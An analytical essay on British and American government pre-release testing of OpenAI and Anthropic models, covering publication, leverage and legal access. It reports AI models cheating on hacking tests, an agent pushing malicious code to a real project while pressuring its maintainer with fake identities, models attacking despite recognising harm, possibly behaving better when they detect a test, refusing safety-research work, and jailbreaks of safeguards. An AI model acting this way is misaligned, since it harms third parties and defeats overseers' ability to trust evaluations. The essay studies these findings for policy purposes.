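He also wants policy to prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Less accountability afterward could save developers a lot of money. Lehane doesn't propose exempting tested companies from lawsuits, but a court might come to treat government testing as evidence that a developer had been careful. In the invented example of an attack that did $10 billion of damage, escaping liability for 1% of it would save OpenAI $100 million, about 30 times the highest estimate of what UK AISI's labour was worth to the company.

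### Who told the story in September 2025

The AI Security Institute left the companies to publish the findings, so the judgement most useful to OpenAI's reputation appeared only in OpenAI's words. OpenAI wrote that, in "UK AISI's view", the company's safeguards had been "substantially strengthened" during the collaboration. The institute didn't repeat this in its own short notice, but it directed readers to OpenAI's post, so it presumably accepted the wording.

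The judgement compares the safeguards in August 2025 with the same safeguards in May, so they could have improved substantially and still have been too weak. UK AISI could still break them at the end. OpenAI disclosed this too, but a busy reader could easily think that the product had passed a government test.

UK AISI might have chosen a different emphasis if it had written the account. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* three months later, it stressed the remaining weaknesses but did not name the models it compared. Readers could therefore find out which companies had repaired flaws, but had much less information about whose safeguards were still weak.

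Apart from the need for secrecy, the company's credibility is a decent reason to let it publish. When it admits that its safeguards failed, it is fairly believable because it has no obvious reason to invent a failure. But it can choose which failures to admit.

### What the institutes are free to publish

Neither OpenAI's post nor UK AISI's notice explains whether a company may review the institute's findings before publication, ask for cuts or delay the release. A right to correct errors and remove dangerous details would be sensible, but a veto would let a company suppress any result it disliked. The full agreements aren't public, so the best available evidence of their terms is what the institutes have done.

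OpenAI says UK AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that one of its models had gone beyond the scope of a test. UK AISI published its report the next day. That gave OpenAI time to check the facts but hardly enough to negotiate over the wording, which suggests that OpenAI had no power to delay the report.

However, this was a security incident on the institute's own systems and affected people outside the test. The rules may differ for a jailbreak, where there is good reason to wait until the company has fixed the flaw.

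OpenAI posted its own account the same day, including a separate case found by Irregular, the private firm that tests its models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A private tester that upsets a developer could lose a customer, whereas UK AISI could lose access but not income.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its terms with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR is investigating incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long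 as it needs. If the institutes and companies published similar details of their agreements, outsiders could better judge how independent the government testers are.

Some confidentiality protects the testers. Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub that, where eligible, external evaluations use settings that prevent it from storing the content. Under those settings, a government tester can ask a revealing question about a weapon without leaving a copy of it on the company's computers.

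UK AISI doesn't call any model safe in its 2025 notice, and it describes its job as evaluating capabilities and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". The testing is voluntary, so developers don't need to pass it before they release a model. Companies therefore receive no safety certificate, but a customer may mistake "tested by the UK government" for one. A disclaimer in a technical report would do little to correct that impression if the customer reads only the company's announcement.

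### Unflattering results from UK AISI

In 2026, UK AISI published several results that embarrassed companies it depends on for access. These results are good evidence that the institute doesn't act as a publicist for developers. But most of them concerned how models behave when given a task, not how well safeguards stop a malicious user, so they can't establish that the institute would be equally frank about a broken safeguard.

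Some of the results were mixed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage in tests of whether models would undermine AI safety research, but two Claude models frequently refused to do the work. In July, the institute reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of hacking exercises sometimes cheated, for instance by taking a prohibited shortcut. They cheated in between 7.8% of attempts (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

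UK AISI's August *Incident Report* was much more serious. It describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' protections against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A person spotted the code and refused it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

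The table combines the institute's figures with Anthropic's count of the Mythos 5 runs, which comes from XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

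The other five models' clean record is weak evidence in their favour, because each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would have no incidents in nine runs about three times in four. The 19 actions also weren't independent, since most came from one long effort by a single agent.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and it had misconfigured some tasks, so the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted way to solve them. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers had attacked real targets. Anthropic also stressed that the institute had removed the normal safeguards, in a statement Shivam quotes in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*.

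UK AISI's willingness to criticise itself makes the report more believable, but the institute may not have had much choice about publishing. It had to tell both GitHub, which hosted the project, and the GitHub users the agent had dealt with, so the story would probably have come out anyway.

UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of independence, because the attacks took place in simulations and no outsider needed to know about them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3%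 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's claim and the institute's finding could both be true, since a model may respect its limits in one kind of scenario and ignore them in another. But a customer who had read only the launch announcement would not have known that Astra did worse than its predecessor on at least one such test. The institute gave that customer a reason to doubt the announcement, though by then OpenAI had been rolling out the model for more than three weeks.

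In October, the institute did not support an explanation that would have helped Anthropic. The two organisations published separate analyses of the July incident on 23 October. Kumari called them a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, but UK AISI (2026) wrote that Anthropic had done its analysis independently.

Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the record of the attack and watched what different models did next. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it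 said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies.

Both analyses found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that improved training might have contributed, while UK AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were being careful because they had recognised the test. A customer would want to know which explanation is right, because an improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, while one that depends on the model recognising a test might not.

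The disagreement was mild, since both explanations could be partly right. Still, the institute gave readers a reason to doubt the improvement on the day Anthropic announced its own findings. An institute that wanted to protect Anthropic's reputation could have welcomed the improvement instead.

UK AISI has a thinner record on safeguards themselves, but its experts did find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against hacking, so at least one result was awkward for a named company. The American record gives more support to the idea that government testing provides companies with cover. Because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, a company can mention CAISI's tests with little risk that CAISI will publish a less flattering account. CAISI's name did appear on a joint assessment with UK AISI in July, but the result was favorable to CAISI's American partners, because the assessment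 found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American models at hacking.

### Whether customers, investors and legislators are persuaded

There may be no direct measure of how government testing affects what these groups think of a company. Researchers could get some idea by showing business customers two descriptions of the same model, only one of which mentions government testing, and asking how much they would trust each with sensitive work. They could also ask what the customers thought the government had approved.

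Credibility could easily be worth more to OpenAI than the testers' free labour, even if it raised sales only slightly. If the institutes' involvement had raised the company's 2025 revenue by 0.03%, it would have taken in an extra $3.9 million. The highest estimate of the value of the testers' time is $3.3 million, though revenue isn't profit.

The clearest sign of an effect on legislators is Narayan's answer to Parliament. He said companies had fixed the vulnerabilities before release, but some fixes came later. MPs who relied on his answer would have thought the companies' products safer at launch than they were. Ministers have their own reasons to describe the partnerships as a success, so they may do more than the institute's researchers to shield a company from criticism.

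Investors matter more now that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public. The publicity from British testing in 2026 probably harmed Anthropic on balance, because the August report led to news stories about Claude deceiving and attacking real people. Anthropic has also published damaging figures itself. One of its assessments found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, so it was prepared to launch without whatever credibility the institute's testing offered.

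## Whether access gives governments leverage

UK AISI could not stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without British testing. Less than three months earlier, the US government had made Anthropic switch off two of its models in a single evening. Testers from both governments knew Anthropic's safeguards well, so that knowledge can't explain why the US government had so much more power over the company.

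### How testing could give a government leverage

Companies usually want to fix flaws that criminals could exploit, so the repairs at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are weak evidence that the testers had leverage. Getting a company to do something costly against its wishes, such as postponing a launch, would be much stronger evidence. There seems to be no public case of UK AISI doing that.

Access could still give governments leverage. If testers report a serious flaw a week before a launch, the company must either delay the launch or release a product that a government knows is flawed. If someone then exploits the flaw, the warning could badly hurt the company's case in court. The same report gives less leverage after the launch, because the company has already taken the risk and withdrawing a product upsets customers.

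The testers can also threaten to publish their findings, but that threat is hard to use. Publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals, and the company could easily dispute a vague warning. The company might also refuse them access next time.

Companies need goodwill from governments, which write the laws they must follow and buy their products. This may largely explain why companies cooperate with government testers, but governments would have this influence even without testers.

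### How dependence could make testers timid

An institute that can't demand access has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it. Suppose UK AISI spends half of its £66 million annual budget on work that needs unreleased models, and that this work is worth what it costs. If a critical report raised the chance of losing a year's access by five percentage points, the expected loss would be £1.65 million. A cautious director would hold back any criticism that seemed worth less than that to the public, even if no company had ever threatened to withdraw access. These figures are invented to illustrate the incentive, which grows as access becomes more valuable.

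Outsiders can't easily detect this kind of caution, because they never see the reports the institute decides not to write. But the timing of one report counts against it. The institute published its unflattering results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after news broke that the White House wanted OpenAI to keep new models from British testers, when a cautious institute would probably have waited.

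Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, was more diplomatic when he wrote to MPs that month about Mythos 5.1. He acknowledged that the institute had no access to the model but stressed its "trusted relationships" and its test of GPT-6 Astra, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. His tone could be a sign of dependence, or he may have seen no point in antagonizing a company he still worked with.

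### What the law allows

UK AISI has no legal power over developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would require legislation. Other British regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block their release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, which accompanied a report in September 2026.

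CAISI's agreements are voluntary too, and so is the testing framework that President Trump established by executive order in June 2026. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports. The department can treat giving a foreigner access to a model as an export, even if the foreigner lives in California. It did so in June, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the move an escalation in the use of export controls.

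The EU has the clearest legal right to inspect a model. Parts of its AI Act that require companies to test their models took effect in August 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Under Article 92, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to check that a company is complying or to investigate a serious risk. If the company refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

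However, the Act covers models that companies offer on the European market, so the Commission would probably struggle to demand access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations.

### The June restrictions

Anthropic releases its most powerful model in two versions. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted organisations. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

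The order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, wrote that Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak, and that the White House worried about China getting access to Mythos 5.

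Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government hasn't published its own evidence.

Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. This testing did not protect Anthropic when officials heard about a narrower jailbreak from someone else. If the reports are right, the government learned of the flaw from Amazon and used export law to act on it, so its leverage didn't depend on its testers. CAISI may have helped officials judge how serious the jailbreak was, but nobody has said so.

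Anthropic complied but argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to every developer. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic pulled the models.

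In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, DW reported. GovCon Wire lists pre-release access and evaluation first among four commitments Anthropic made to the US government.

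In the clearest case of leverage on the public record, the US government already had the power to stop Anthropic's sales and afterwards got a promise of more access. That is the reverse of the usual argument, which is that access gives a government power over companies.

Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is odd because the system is supposed to be voluntary. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* criticised the government for having no set process. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

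British MPs took the restrictions as a warning. In July, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, said that Britain risked having its access to technology cut off "at the whim of its partners", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. The government had believed that a country could get what it needed from others by having something they wanted, without owning every part of the technology. The committee found this view inadequate, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. UK AISI is a good example of what Britain has to offer, and its access came into question less than two months later.

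### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. OpenAI had just let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing two days later, so the institute still had pre-release access to at least one company's models.

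On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, citing a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. All three sources were anonymous, and the White House did not comment.

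The senior official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American testers had already finished with it or the policy was newer than the official implied.

It is also unclear how far the companies complied. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI wouldn't get to test these models, but neither company confirmed this.

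The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He didn't list the others. Politico's report had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model is weak evidence that the institute had regained access to those two companies' models.

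Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute got its access back after 17 days. That figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. The interruption for Mythos 5.1 lasted at least 40 days if it ended on 11 October, and Narayan didn't mention that model.

The table separates the parts of the story by how good the evidence is.

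| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| UK AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete's letter to MPs |
| The White House asked companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American tests were complete | Unnamed American and British sources |
| The White House reversed its position by 11 October | The Telegraph's report, and Narayan's speech the next day |
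| UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan's speech |
| Washington caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Press reports that disagree |
| Anthropic was punishing UK AISI for its August report | None found |

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Some reports state as fact that Washington was responsible for the restriction on Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House gave its order in September, "prompting" Anthropic to restrict the model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also linked the restriction to the White House. But Anthropic released the model on September 1, and testing before release would have had to happen in August. An order from September could hardly have caused the decision, unless Butcher was using the date of the news reports rather than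 the date of the order.

Other accounts are more tentative. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request so far. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site whose article seems to be based on the Financial Times's reporting, said some British officials suspected an American request but had no confirmation. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

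An American request is still the most plausible cause. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners, and two months earlier it had promised Lutnick that it would cooperate on future models. The main evidence against this explanation is that UK AISI tested the earlier Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could use it, as eWeek pointed out. American policy may have become stricter in between.

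Anthropic is much less likely to have withheld the new model in retaliation for the institute's August report on Mythos 5. It told the institute that nobody outside the United States had the model, and it didn't need to exclude everyone else to punish one critic. It also kept working with UK AISI on the incident, and both published analyses in October. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved in the same tests, and OpenAI still shared its next major model.

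### Which government has the leverage

The United States clearly has more leverage over the developers than the United Kingdom does, although CAISI has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The companies are American, so the US government can restrict whom they serve, and after June they knew it would. That probably explains why a request was enough in the autumn. A company that refused the White House risked losing its foreign customers again, which was a bigger risk than some embarrassment in London for refusing UK AISI.

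Britain got its access back within weeks, so it has some influence in Washington. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, while Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles at which ministers talked to technology executives, NDTV Profit reported. Both explanations depend on personal diplomacy. American officials may also have wanted the institute's help with work that CAISI lacks the staff to do, but there is no public evidence that this affected the decision.

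Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The US government can withdraw its consent at any time, and the institute's expertise won't prevent that. The institute can still influence developers by telling them something useful about their products, but only while both the developers and the US government allow it access.

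### A legal right to test

The obvious remedy is a law requiring developers to submit their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that Britain should replace the voluntary arrangement with statutory powers. The latest proposal is in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), which lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British AI law. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

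The bill would create a regulator separate from UK AISI, with powers to require independent checks of safety claims, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Such a law would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that was also under pressure from its own government. Suppose Parliament passed it and the White House then asked Anthropic to keep a new model from British testers. Anthropic could break British law, refuse the White House's request or keep the model out of Britain. It would probably keep the model out, and Britain would lose both the product and the chance to test it. But the law could help even if Britain never enforced it, because American officials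 might hesitate to make a request that would shut an American company out of a whole market.

A legal right might also get the testers less than they receive now. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company talk openly about its known weaknesses, as Anthropic did in 2025. People talk less freely to someone who can fine them, which is a good reason to keep the regulator separate from the testers, as the committee proposes. The campaign group ControlAI would instead turn UK AISI into the regulator. That would combine the powers and the expertise, but any conversation with a tester could then become evidence against the company.

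Another objection is that nobody yet knows what the rules should require. The Tony Blair Institute noted that AI safety standards were still at an early stage, and that there was debate about whether to delay a new regulator. This is a better argument against setting a pass mark than against requiring access, because Parliament could make companies let the government's institute test their models long before anyone agrees on how safe a model has to be.

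Compulsory testing could also favour the richest developers, which can most easily afford it. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* made this point about OpenAI, which now supports mandatory rules. However, OpenAI wants those rules to focus on the biggest companies. The public already pays for UK AISI's tests, so the extra cost to a small developer might be modest.

The government hasn't committed to any of this. Narayan said in August that he would consider compulsory testing if necessary. In October, he planned changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but Butcher described these as stricter requirements for companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. Those would not give the institute access to models. A backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI was due for debate on 13 November, though Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While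 UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further without government support.

### Access as a condition of government contracts

Ministers could also refuse to buy AI models from any company that won't let UK AISI test them. This might not need a new law, and it would apply only to companies that want the government's business. It would be easy to justify, since hospitals and tax offices have good reason to want tested products.

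A British threat to boycott these models would be fairly weak, however, because the government needs them for its own defence. Narayan said two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The government also relies on donated models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free credits for British biosecurity work.

Withdrawing government business doesn't seem to have given the United States much leverage either. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reportedly continued into September, months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Losing the British government's business would probably matter even less to Anthropic. The export controls led it to make new commitments in 18 days because they affected nearly all of its customers.

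### A wider role for the institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. They want the institute to help British companies that test AI systems become trusted suppliers, including for critical infrastructure, where the government may insist on domestic testers. A national accreditation body could then certify those companies. The government estimates that the British AI testing industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

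They also want the institute to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Much of this work doesn't require confidential information from Anthropic or OpenAI. A wider role might therefore make the institute more secure and more willing to publish a harsh finding, because it would still have useful work to do if a company stopped cooperating for a while.

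But the institute would need a political decision to widen its remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. Ministers also wouldn't learn from supplier certification how well the next American model's safeguards will hold.

### An agreement with Washington

A written agreement would make Britain's dependence on American consent less of a problem. The Commons business committee wants ministers to publish their objectives for the 2027 G20 presidency within three months, and to include among them international cooperation on model access and safety assessments. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so a binding treaty looks unlikely while he is in office.

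American proposals would leave Washington in charge. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September relies on the companies to police themselves. Lehane, writing for OpenAI in July, wanted Congress to put CAISI at the centre of testing. He also promoted Sam Altman's idea of an American-led international forum, whose members would get access to the technology if they followed its rules. British testers might find access on those terms more dependable than a minister's lobbying, but the United States would still have the most say over the rules.
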